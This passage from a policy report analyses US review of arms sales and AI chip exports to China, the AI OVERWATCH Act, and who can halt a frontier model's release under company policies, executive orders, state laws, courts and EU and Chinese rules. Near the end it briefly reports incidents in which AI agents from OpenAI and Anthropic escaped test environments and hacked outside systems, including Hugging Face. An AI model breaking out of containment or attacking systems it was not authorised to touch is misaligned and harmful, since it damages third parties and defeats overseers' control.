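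Narrowing the waiver would have been easier to defend than repealing it. Congress already had a model in the Foreign Assistance Act, whose separate waiver is capped at $750 million a year for cash arms sales, less than a tenth of the 2019 package. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) argues that Congress now has an opportunity to start limiting the president's emergency powers more generally.

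### What a drafter can learn

The exceptions to a review period matter more than its length. A law could require a 60-day review of every major transfer and still have little effect if an official can end the review by signing a certificate. Congress could narrow the exception by requiring the president to certify that the goods will arrive within a fixed time, perhaps 60 days. Ammunition from stock would qualify, but anything slower, such as missiles that haven't been built, would go through the ordinary review. A limit on value would help restrict the exception for goods that can ship quickly. The law should also state that a waiver covers only the quantities in the original certificate, so that later additions need their own review.

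Notice thresholds need a rule against splitting orders. If Congress must receive notice of any sale above $14 million, a buyer who wants $39 million of the same component could avoid the notice by placing three orders of $13 million each. A law can prevent this by adding up a buyer's orders for similar items over a year, including orders from related companies. It also has to define similar items carefully, because sellers have an incentive to design products just below a technical threshold, as has happened with AI chips. Reviewing thousands of small transfers one by one would overwhelm the committees, but a quarterly list would let members notice when small shipments begin to replace a large one they have put on hold.

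Informal understandings are the hardest part to fix because, since *Chadha*, a statute cannot make a hold binding. A statute could still make the informal stage compulsory by requiring, for example, 30 days of confidential consultation before formal notice. An administration could then reject a member's objection, but only after the 30 days had passed.

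## Who decides on AI chip exports, and what would congressional review change?

The executive branch alone decides whether an advanced AI chip may be sold to China. Congress delegated that power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which does not require the government to notify Congress before approving a sale. Several bills would change this, and the AI OVERWATCH Act has advanced furthest. Congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill.

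### How BIS licenses a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides by regulation which chips need a licence and for which destinations. The main test is technical, and one of its measures, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800 on this measure. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a particular product by writing to its maker, without public notice.

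The exporter then applies, naming the chip, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. An executive order that President Clinton signed in 1995, Executive Order 12981, sets the steps:

- BIS has nine days to check the application and refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy.
- Each department has 30 days to make a recommendation. The order counts silence as no objection.
- If the departments disagree, the Commerce official who chairs an interagency committee decides. A department that loses can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the president.
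- The process is supposed to finish within 90 days, although the clock stops for some delays, such as waiting for the applicant to answer questions.

The Pentagon can therefore delay a licence and escalate the decision to more senior officials, but it cannot stop a sale that the president wants. A president could also change these steps without Congress, because they are set by executive order.

Congress learns about licences mostly after the fact. The 2018 Act keeps applications confidential, but Commerce must give them to the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee on request, so the member has to know what to ask for. In August 2025 the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act added a yearly report to Congress on licence applications. The report covers buyers in China and other arms-embargoed countries only if they are on certain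 US government blacklists, so it can omit a sale to a Chinese cloud company that isn't on those lists. Sales of major weapons to most countries require advance notice to Congress once they reach $14 million, which would buy fewer than 500 H200s at roughly $30,000 a chip.

### Is the executive fast, informed and consistent?

Khawam gives the usual argument for delegating export decisions to the executive branch, that it is better placed than Congress to make detailed judgments quickly. The export decisions of 2025 and 2026 are a fair test of this argument.

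In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China and other arms-embargoed countries remained largely shut out. The rule also created the first export control on model weights, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations unless their weights were already public.

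Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, arguing that it would stifle innovation and insult dozens of friendly countries by placing them in a second tier. But BIS left the category for weights in its regulations until November 2026, so for about 18 months the regulations contained a licence requirement for sending weights abroad that the agency had promised not to enforce.

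The second decision concerned the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to fall just below the existing limits. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, which in effect stopped sales. The administration reversed itself in July, and in August President Trump said Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of the revenue.

In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip. BIS published the rule the following month. It applies to chips up to a set performance limit and attaches several conditions:

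- The exporter must show that American customers will not go short.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.
- The exporter must certify that the Chinese buyer checks its own customers, to keep the military from using the chips.
- Shipments of each chip to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States.

The government also collects a 25 percent tariff on the chips before they reach China. Khawam notes that the cap would allow nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026.

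The most recent decision, the rule on remote access to computing power abroad, took effect on November 19, 2026, and tightened the controls again. Six days earlier, Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) described Chinese AI companies trying to rent computing power abroad before Washington acted.

The executive branch can act quickly once it decides to. Congress could not have stopped H20 sales within days, as the executive branch did. But the executive branch has been much slower to notice or close gaps in its rules. BIS restricted Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips in October 2023, a year after the rule that Nvidia had designed them to avoid, and Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad for years before the remote-access rule.

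The claim that officials are better informed than Congress is half right. They see intelligence and confidential applications that few members of Congress see, and they have engineers to interpret them. But they depend on exporters for much of their information about what happens after a sale. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed bad actors in a complex supply chain (Touchberry (2026), *Huang faces bipartisan criticism for claiming ignorance on China chip exports*). Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, rejected that explanation and accused Huang of dismissing national security warnings (PBS News (2026), *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'*). If Huang is right, Nvidia cannot tell where its chips end up, and licensing officials who rely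 on exporters' certifications are unlikely to know more.

Consistency is the weakest part of the case. A new president is entitled to drop a predecessor's rule, so the end of the diffusion framework proves little. The H20 and H200 decisions are harder to excuse, because one administration went from banning a weaker chip to allowing a much stronger one in eight months. There were also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick disagreed over chip exports, and in November 2026 senators wanted to question them together, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026).

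The administration could answer that it changed course deliberately, because it was bargaining with China. Khawam describes this as a break with the long-standing American position that national security controls are not negotiable. The bargaining has done little for chip sales. Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the H20 and later told them to pause their H200 orders, and by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence.

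### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump's announcement on the H200. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, with one member voting present. Khawam explains that the amended text sets out two classes of chips for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and certain other arms-embargoed countries.

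Congress could review export licences for chips such as the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Commerce would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee at least 30 days before approving a licence, and Congress could block the licence by enacting a joint resolution.

Commerce would have to refuse every licence for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's top Blackwell models. The same ban would cover some weaker chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, if they exceed the processing thresholds for review. Nvidia could still seek a licence for the H200, but it could not export a new chip designed to fall just below the ban's limits, as it did with the H20 under the old limits.

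The committee text would also cancel licences already granted for these chips and freeze new ones until 14 days after the administration gives Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI.

Other parts of the bill loosen controls. American cloud companies that qualify as a "Trusted United States Person" could put chips in data centres in most other countries without some of the licences they now need. The companies would have to keep ownership and control of the chips and meet security standards. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle are likely to benefit. The sponsors want allies to build on American systems, and large companies with a lot to lose are probably safer custodians than small resellers. But American ownership alone does not stop a Chinese customer from renting the chips, so rules on remote access matter a great deal to this exemption.

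Even the strictest version would leave many of the executive's recent decisions outside congressional review. Congress would review approvals of sales to adversaries, so a president could still ban a chip overnight, withdraw a rule that protects allies' access, or change the limits for friendly countries. The April 2025 ban on the H20 would not have required notice to Congress. Its reversal in July might not have required notice either, because the H20 probably falls below the bill's processing thresholds, although Khawam thinks the separate memory bandwidth thresholds may cover it. The bill also covers only chips, so it would not require congressional review of a developer's sale of its model's weights abroad.

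### The versions differ

Press accounts often describe the Act as one bill, but its most important period has changed:

| Version | Ban on the most advanced chips | Review period for other advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| House committee text, January 2026 | No end date | 30 days, or 60 during the summer recess |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | Two years | 30 days |
| Version agreed for the defence bill, December 2026 | At least 18 months | 30 days |

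The January text would let Commerce change the thresholds that define each class, but only starting 24 months after it submitted the strategy. Khawam observes that this wait would have taken up most of Trump's second term. Commerce would also need other agencies' agreement and a finding that the change would not harm national security, and it would have to consult Congress 30 days ahead.

Senators Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced their version on April 30. It would write the licence requirement into the Export Control Reform Act itself (U.S. Congress, *AI OVERWATCH Act*). In July a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill cut the ban from two years to 18 months, according to a press article reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). If Trump signs the 18-month version at the end of 2026, the ban could expire in mid-2028, about seven months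 before he leaves office.

The July version would also place more requirements on Commerce before it approves a licence for a less advanced chip. According to a release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the department would have to certify to Congress that the export would not reduce American supply, break existing controls on users, or help unauthorised parties use the chips remotely, and it could not issue blanket approvals. The certifications would give members specific claims to check, which a bare notice of a sale does not. But their reliability would depend on the information behind them, and information about how chips are used inside China is poor.

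### How it compares with arms-sale review

The sponsors present the bill as arms-sale review for chips. The January text does borrow the AECA's central mechanism, but it departs from the older law in several ways:

| Feature | Arms sales under the AECA | AI chips under the January text |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers notice | The value of the sale | The performance of the chip |
| Buyers covered | All foreign countries | China and other adversaries |
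| Review period | 15 days for close allies, 30 for others | 30 days, or 60 during the summer recess |
| Senate committee | Foreign Relations | Banking |
| How Congress blocks a sale | Joint resolution of disapproval | The same |
| Outright ban | State sponsors of terrorism, with a waiver | The most advanced chips, with no waiver |
| Emergency waiver of the review | Yes | No |
| Informal notice | By custom since 1976 | None |

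The trigger suits this purpose better than the arms-sale threshold. A buyer can divide an arms order to keep it below the notice threshold, but an order for a single H200 would still contain a covered chip. The disadvantage is that if BIS received hundreds of small applications, two committees would have to read hundreds of notices. The likely buyers are a few large Chinese technology companies, so the volume should be manageable unless they start ordering through many subsidiaries.

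The longer summer period fixes a weakness of the AECA, which counts the August recess as review time. If Commerce sent notice on August 2, 2027, it could not approve the licence until October 1, several weeks after members normally return.

The chip bill's lack of a waiver matters more, given how freely presidents have used the one in the AECA. Khawam thinks the omission is defensible, because the AECA covers allies who may be under attack, while this bill covers only adversaries. It is hard to imagine an emergency that would require the United States to rush AI chips to China or Iran, so a waiver would mainly let a president bypass the review.

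### One H200 licence under both bills

A much stricter alternative, the House bill *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025*, would ban exports of advanced AI chips to China unless Commerce approved the sale and Congress then enacted a joint resolution approving it. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, drafted the bill in August 2025. Its processing threshold for an advanced chip is 2,400, and the H200's processing performance is more than six times that.

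Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 20,000 H200s, worth about $600 million, to a Chinese cloud company. The other departments do not object, the administration has submitted its strategy, and Commerce is ready to approve the sale on Monday, March 1, 2027.

| | Present rules | AI OVERWATCH Act (January text) | No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | BIS issues the licence | BIS notifies the two committees | Commerce finds the sale to be in the national interest |
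| March 31 | Chips may already be in China | BIS can issue the licence | Last day for Commerce to report to Congress |
| After that | A committee can ask for the file | Congress can still pass an ordinary law | Nvidia waits for Congress to vote |
| If Congress does nothing | The sale goes ahead | The sale goes ahead | The sale fails |

Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, opponents would probably fail to block the licence, as opponents of arms sales always have. The review would delay Nvidia's sale by a month, and two congressional committees would know the customer's name while the sale was still pending. An administration that expected an embarrassing debate might add conditions or drop the buyer.

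Krishnamoorthi's bill also sets a 30-day limit, but it applies to Commerce's report, and Congress has no deadline to act. The report must name the chip, the recipient and the intended use, and include the government's analysis of the risks. The bill provides no fast track to force a vote, so the leaders of either chamber could stop the sale by not bringing the resolution to the floor. Chips lose value quickly, so a Chinese buyer would have little reason to wait for Congress to approve the sale.

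In practice this would work as a ban that Congress could lift for a particular sale. The ban would expire after three years and would not cover diplomatic posts, repairs or humanitarian exports. The humanitarian exemption is loose because the secretary of commerce alone decides what qualifies. A secretary could use it to approve sales to hospital networks, for example.

A larger gap is that the bill covers only exports to China and to entities controlled by or acting for the Chinese state or Communist Party. A private operator in Malaysia could buy H200s and rent them to a Chinese company without a vote in Congress, although the remote-access rule of November 2026 now covers some of those deals.

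### The objections and the replies

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who agreed that the AI OVERWATCH Act attacks presidential authority, also argues that China will build AI systems whatever the United States does, and that it is better for Washington if those systems run on American chips. In his view, strict controls give the Chinese market to the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon, which can use the revenue to catch up, while sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and give the United States something to withhold later.

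The 30-day notice adds delay and uncertainty for chipmakers, and Khawam estimates that the ban would close a market worth tens of billions of dollars as new chips appear. Huang publicly opposed the bill early in 2026. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to keep chip controls out of the defence bill to avoid harming the industry.

The sponsors reply that the buyers are the problem. When the committee approved the bill, Mast argued that Nvidia wanted to sell millions of chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent". The Pentagon lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, though it is best known for games and messaging. Representative Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called on the government to "starve China of the compute they need to compete", in a statement released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

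Recent evidence supports the sponsors on the main point. Sacks's theory requires Chinese companies to become dependent on American chips, but Beijing has worked to prevent that. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association said in January 2026 that the purpose of importing chips was to help China catch up, and that imports would not weaken its determination to develop its own. China's factories also can't make enough chips to meet demand. While that lasts, each American chip adds to China's total instead of replacing one from Huawei. Sacks could still be right about the longer run, since a company that can't buy from Nvidia has a strong reason to invest in an alternative.

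Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has compared selling these chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

These arguments bear more on whether to sell chips to China than on who should decide. A supporter of sales could accept a review period, because most sales would still go through. Someone who wants a ban might reject review as too weak, since a president can nearly always prevail over Congress. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wants to prohibit all AI chip exports to China, which would leave no such sales for Congress to review.

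### Can the review work without cooperation?

Khawam supports congressional oversight but doubts that copying the formal procedure for arms sales will be enough. The chip bill includes the 30-day review but not the informal stage before it, when committees do most of their bargaining over arms sales.

Congress could not easily add that stage. Khawam thinks writing the informal process into law would be counterproductive, because the process depends on being voluntary and confidential. The State Department tolerates holds partly because it fears stricter laws if it ignores them. An administration that opposed the chip bill from the start might not feel that restraint. Commerce could send the minimum notice, wait 30 days and issue the licence.

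That probably describes the first year well, but it may be too pessimistic about later ones. Informal notice of arms sales is also voluntary, yet it has lasted through administrations of both parties. Commerce has reason to bargain with the Senate Banking Committee, which handles its export legislation and can call Commerce officials to testify. Even a hostile administration would have to disclose each sale before approving it, which it doesn't have to do now.

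Khawam would instead drop the outright ban and put the most advanced chips under review too, with no emergency waiver. Unlike a statutory ban, a review procedure can adapt, and it lets an administration quietly withdraw a sale that meets resistance. But as Khawam acknowledges, this plan depends even more on an executive branch that takes Congress seriously. If a president were unwilling to do so, review alone would let Blackwell chips go to China after a month's delay, unless two-thirds of both chambers objected. The 18-month limit on the ban in the later versions reasonably addresses the worry that bans become outdated, because supporters would have to win another vote to extend it.

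### Where the measure stands in the defence bill

The sponsors have used the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress passes it every year and presidents are reluctant to veto it. They first tried in September 2025, when Banks and Warren proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2025). It would have given American customers a right of first refusal on chips that a chipmaker applied to export to China, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Jim Banks' AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025). The Senate passed it, but negotiators left it out of the final law that December. The White House reportedly opposed it after protests from Nvidia, which denied that American customers were losing out, according to The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025).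 The January 2026 rule on the H200 nevertheless adopted some of the amendment's protections for American buyers.

Banks tried again with the AI OVERWATCH Act. On July 14, 2026, the senator's office announced that the Act was in the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027, though it was actually in a managers' amendment, a package that the bill's leaders planned to add on the floor. That afternoon, Democrats voted against starting debate because they objected to the Iran war and the bill's cost. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) indicates that, as of mid-October, the House had passed its defence bill but the Senate's was still the committee version.

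The politics of chip exports shifted in November, when Huang briefly left Nvidia's leadership during a scandal involving Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" in Congress for limiting exports, Reuters reported. Some members also sought oversight of how Commerce had handled export policy (Mollenkamp (2026), in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*).

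The last holdout was Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. On December 3 Scott agreed to attach three chip bills to the defence bill, after House and Senate leaders had already done so, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The three are:

- the AI OVERWATCH Act, with the ban of at least 18 months, the 30-day review and new language on remote access;
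- the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced chips they ship abroad;
- the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment and press allies to do the same.

As of December 4, 2026, the AI OVERWATCH Act was part of an agreement among congressional leaders but was not yet law. Bloomberg expected the negotiators to release the combined defence bill within days. Both chambers would then have to pass the bill, and either the president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override a veto.

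The prospects look better than they did for GAIN AI. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants its military spending and money for the Iran war. In the same report, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures will pass. But Trump can still bargain over the bill's contents before it reaches his desk, and GAIN AI was dropped at that stage.

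## Who can stop the release of a frontier model today?

An American developer can release a frontier model in the United States without any official's approval. The people who can routinely stop a release therefore work for the developer or sit on its board. Courts and foreign regulators can intervene in some cases, and several proposals in Congress would give an American official that power too.

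### Who decides inside the companies

At OpenAI, a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a new model's risks and recommends whether its safeguards are good enough. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves the final decision to OpenAI's leadership, so Sam Altman, the chief executive, can overrule the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule Altman. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that this committee could halt a release even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds.

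The committee's veto is the clearest at any of the three leading American developers, because Altman does not sit on the committee and OpenAI made the commitment to officials who can go to court over it. But directors who confront a chief executive still need support from outside the board. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A committee that halted a launch could face similar pressure, although delaying a product is a much smaller step than removing the chief executive.

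Anthropic's written rules provide a weaker veto. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Before going ahead, they must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest, but neither has to agree. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy. In February 2026, it dropped a promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short and made any delay depend partly on its position relative to competitors.

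The Trust has stronger but less direct power over Dario Amodei, the chief executive, because it elects a majority of the directors, who can replace him. Ordinary shareholders have almost no say. A single share held for the company's seven co-founders, including Amodei, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on nearly everything else, according to its October 2026 filing to go public.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires a written safety case for any model that reaches one of its danger levels. The model can go on general release only after a "corporate governance body" finds that case adequate. In practice, councils of Google executives and staff fill that role. Alphabet's chief executive can stop a launch for any reason, but the framework names nobody outside management who can stop a launch he wants.

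### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because it was unusually good at breaking into software. The company instead gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. On June 9 it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

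The public therefore waited about two months for this class of model. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice. The jump in exploitation supports some caution, and the two months gave defenders a head start that an ordinary launch would not have.

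No law required the delay, and nothing public suggests that anyone at Anthropic had to force it on Dario Amodei, the chief executive, so it was restraint, not a veto. Amodei later cited Mythos in *Policy on the AI Exponential* as proof that AI models had become "tools of global and national strategic consequence".

Anthropic also chose which organisations got the model first. A hospital or bank left out of the programme had to defend itself without a tool that its competitors might have, and it had no one to appeal to. A private company probably should not make that choice alone, even if it chooses well.

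Since then, the company has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January. Amodei said the extra time had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

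Competition limits how long this can last. Lotz reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI also disclosed on November 30 that it had paused training its most capable models in September, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the new proposals (Parekh, 2026). But each company decides for itself when to resume, and a company that waits has no assurance that the others will.

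### What the federal government may ask for

The federal government tests frontier models mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the government before public release, with CAISI leading the evaluations, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar agreements in 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute.

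CAISI's researchers look for risks in areas such as hacking, biology and a model's ability to act on its own. They may receive versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, as JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* explains. Tests of a model that refuses dangerous requests can miss what it would do for someone who got around the refusals. CAISI can test what a developer hands over and report its findings to the developer, but it isn't a regulator and can't demand a model or forbid its release.

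In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate arrangement for models with advanced hacking abilities. Its text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in three steps:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.
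- The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government together choose trusted partners who get the model early, to strengthen critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. Nothing in the relevant section of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. If the NSA finds on day 20 that a model can take over a power grid, the government can start fixing the grid, warn the company and ask it to wait, but the order gives the government no power to stop the release.

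The order also has gaps. Its test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous for biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The 30 days end when the model goes to other trusted partners, which could be long or only shortly before its public release. The order never mentions CAISI, and Commerce takes part only as one of the departments to consult, through the head of the standards institute that CAISI belongs to.

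The third step at least addresses one objection to the Mythos release by giving the government a say in who gets access first, although the developer can still decline the government's help.

Trump was due to sign a stricter, broader order on May 21 but put it off. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) attributes the delay to reported calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The May draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The draft already ruled out mandatory licensing, although some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to "an FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press'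 *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

Officials presented the resulting framework to the leading companies at the White House on August 4. The companies there, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only selected companies would know the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that the administration had still not released the framework.

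Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers. The case for keeping the list of participants or the general procedure secret seems weaker. Congress cannot easily judge whether a voluntary system works if it doesn't know which models went through it or whether any company changed its plans as a result.

The chief executives of the leading companies have also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic had already let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Amodei says the accord called for similar steps across the industry. Such access could produce much better information than a 30-day test, but a company can still leave the accord.

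### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government because their laws bind the largest developers, but none of the three states lets an official stop a release.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

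SB 53 makes a company's own promises partly enforceable. A large developer that does not follow its published framework breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework says that a model will not go on sale until it passes a certain test, selling it before then is illegal. The rule is useful, but because companies write their own frameworks, it also gives them a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break.

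New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has similar requirements for developers of the same size but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to the news site The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The tougher bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given the attorney general grounds to ask a court to block a release. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban before she signed the bill.

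Illinois's SB 315 starts at the same time. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can find that a company broke its own rules, but the audit may come months after a release, and the auditor can't reverse the release.

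The fines are a weak deterrent. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company these laws treat as large, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. The laws matter more for the information they produce, without which courts, journalists and future regulators would know much less about internal models.

### What a court could order

Two lawsuits filed in California in November 2026 seek remedies that these laws do not provide. On November 12, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits cite the companies' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Four days later, the state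 of California sued OpenAI, blaming inadequate safeguards for a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. The main one, the Unfair Competition Law, lets a judge order a company to stop an unlawful or unfair practice, including a planned one. The judge can issue a preliminary injunction before trial and, in an urgent case, a temporary restraining order within days. In principle, a judge could forbid a company to release a particular model next week, which is a more direct power than any American official outside the courts has.

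Getting such an order would be hard. For a preliminary injunction, the plaintiffs must show that they are reasonably likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than stopping the company. The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property. The California Supreme Court made this somewhat easier in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), when it accepted as a loss the staff time an organisation had diverted to fight the practice. The attorney general can sue under the same law without showing any loss.

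California judges can also decline relief under this law if the case would make them settle complex economic policy that lawmakers or regulators should decide. A judge may well decline a request to halt all frontier development at five companies for this reason. Narrower orders are more plausible, such as requiring OpenAI to isolate its agents properly during hacking tests, appointing an outside monitor, or keeping one named model off the market until the company fixes a specific fault.

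An order against publishing model weights raises a further problem because it may restrict speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel treated encryption source code as protected speech and struck down a licensing rule on its export, although the court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing. The argument is weaker for model weights because people don't read or write them to exchange ideas, as programmers do with source code. A developer would surely still raise it, and it would apply equally to a licensing law that covered open weights.

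A company can appeal an injunction, but in California's state courts an appeal does not usually suspend an order that forbids something, so the model would stay off the market unless a higher court stepped in. Even a short injunction could take up much of the model's time at the frontier, which gives judges a reason to be careful and companies a reason to settle.

### The European and Chinese powers

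Regulators in the European Union and China can both keep a model from the public, but China requires permission before release, while the EU lets developers release first.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93, it can then ask the developer to fix a breach or reduce a serious risk and, where necessary, to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

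A developer does not need the European Commission's approval to launch a model. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the legal test for "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A dangerous model could therefore be on sale for some time before the Commission finished an evaluation. Withdrawal would work for a hosted model but would achieve little for published weights.

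The Commission may soon have its first test. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission can withdraw a product but has little authority over what a company does with a model before selling it.

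China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require a company to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering the public a service capable of influencing opinion. Most chatbots fall into this category. A service that opens without registering risks suspension.

| | European Union | China |
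|---|---|---|
| When the regulator acts | Usually after the model is on the market | Before the service opens to the public |
| If the regulator does nothing | The model stays on sale | The service cannot lawfully open |
| Main concern | Large-scale risks to safety, health and rights | Forbidden content, along with privacy and security |
| Deadline for the regulator | None | None in the measures themselves |
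| Use inside the company | Largely outside the power | Exempt |
| Appeal | The EU's courts | Chinese courts, in principle |

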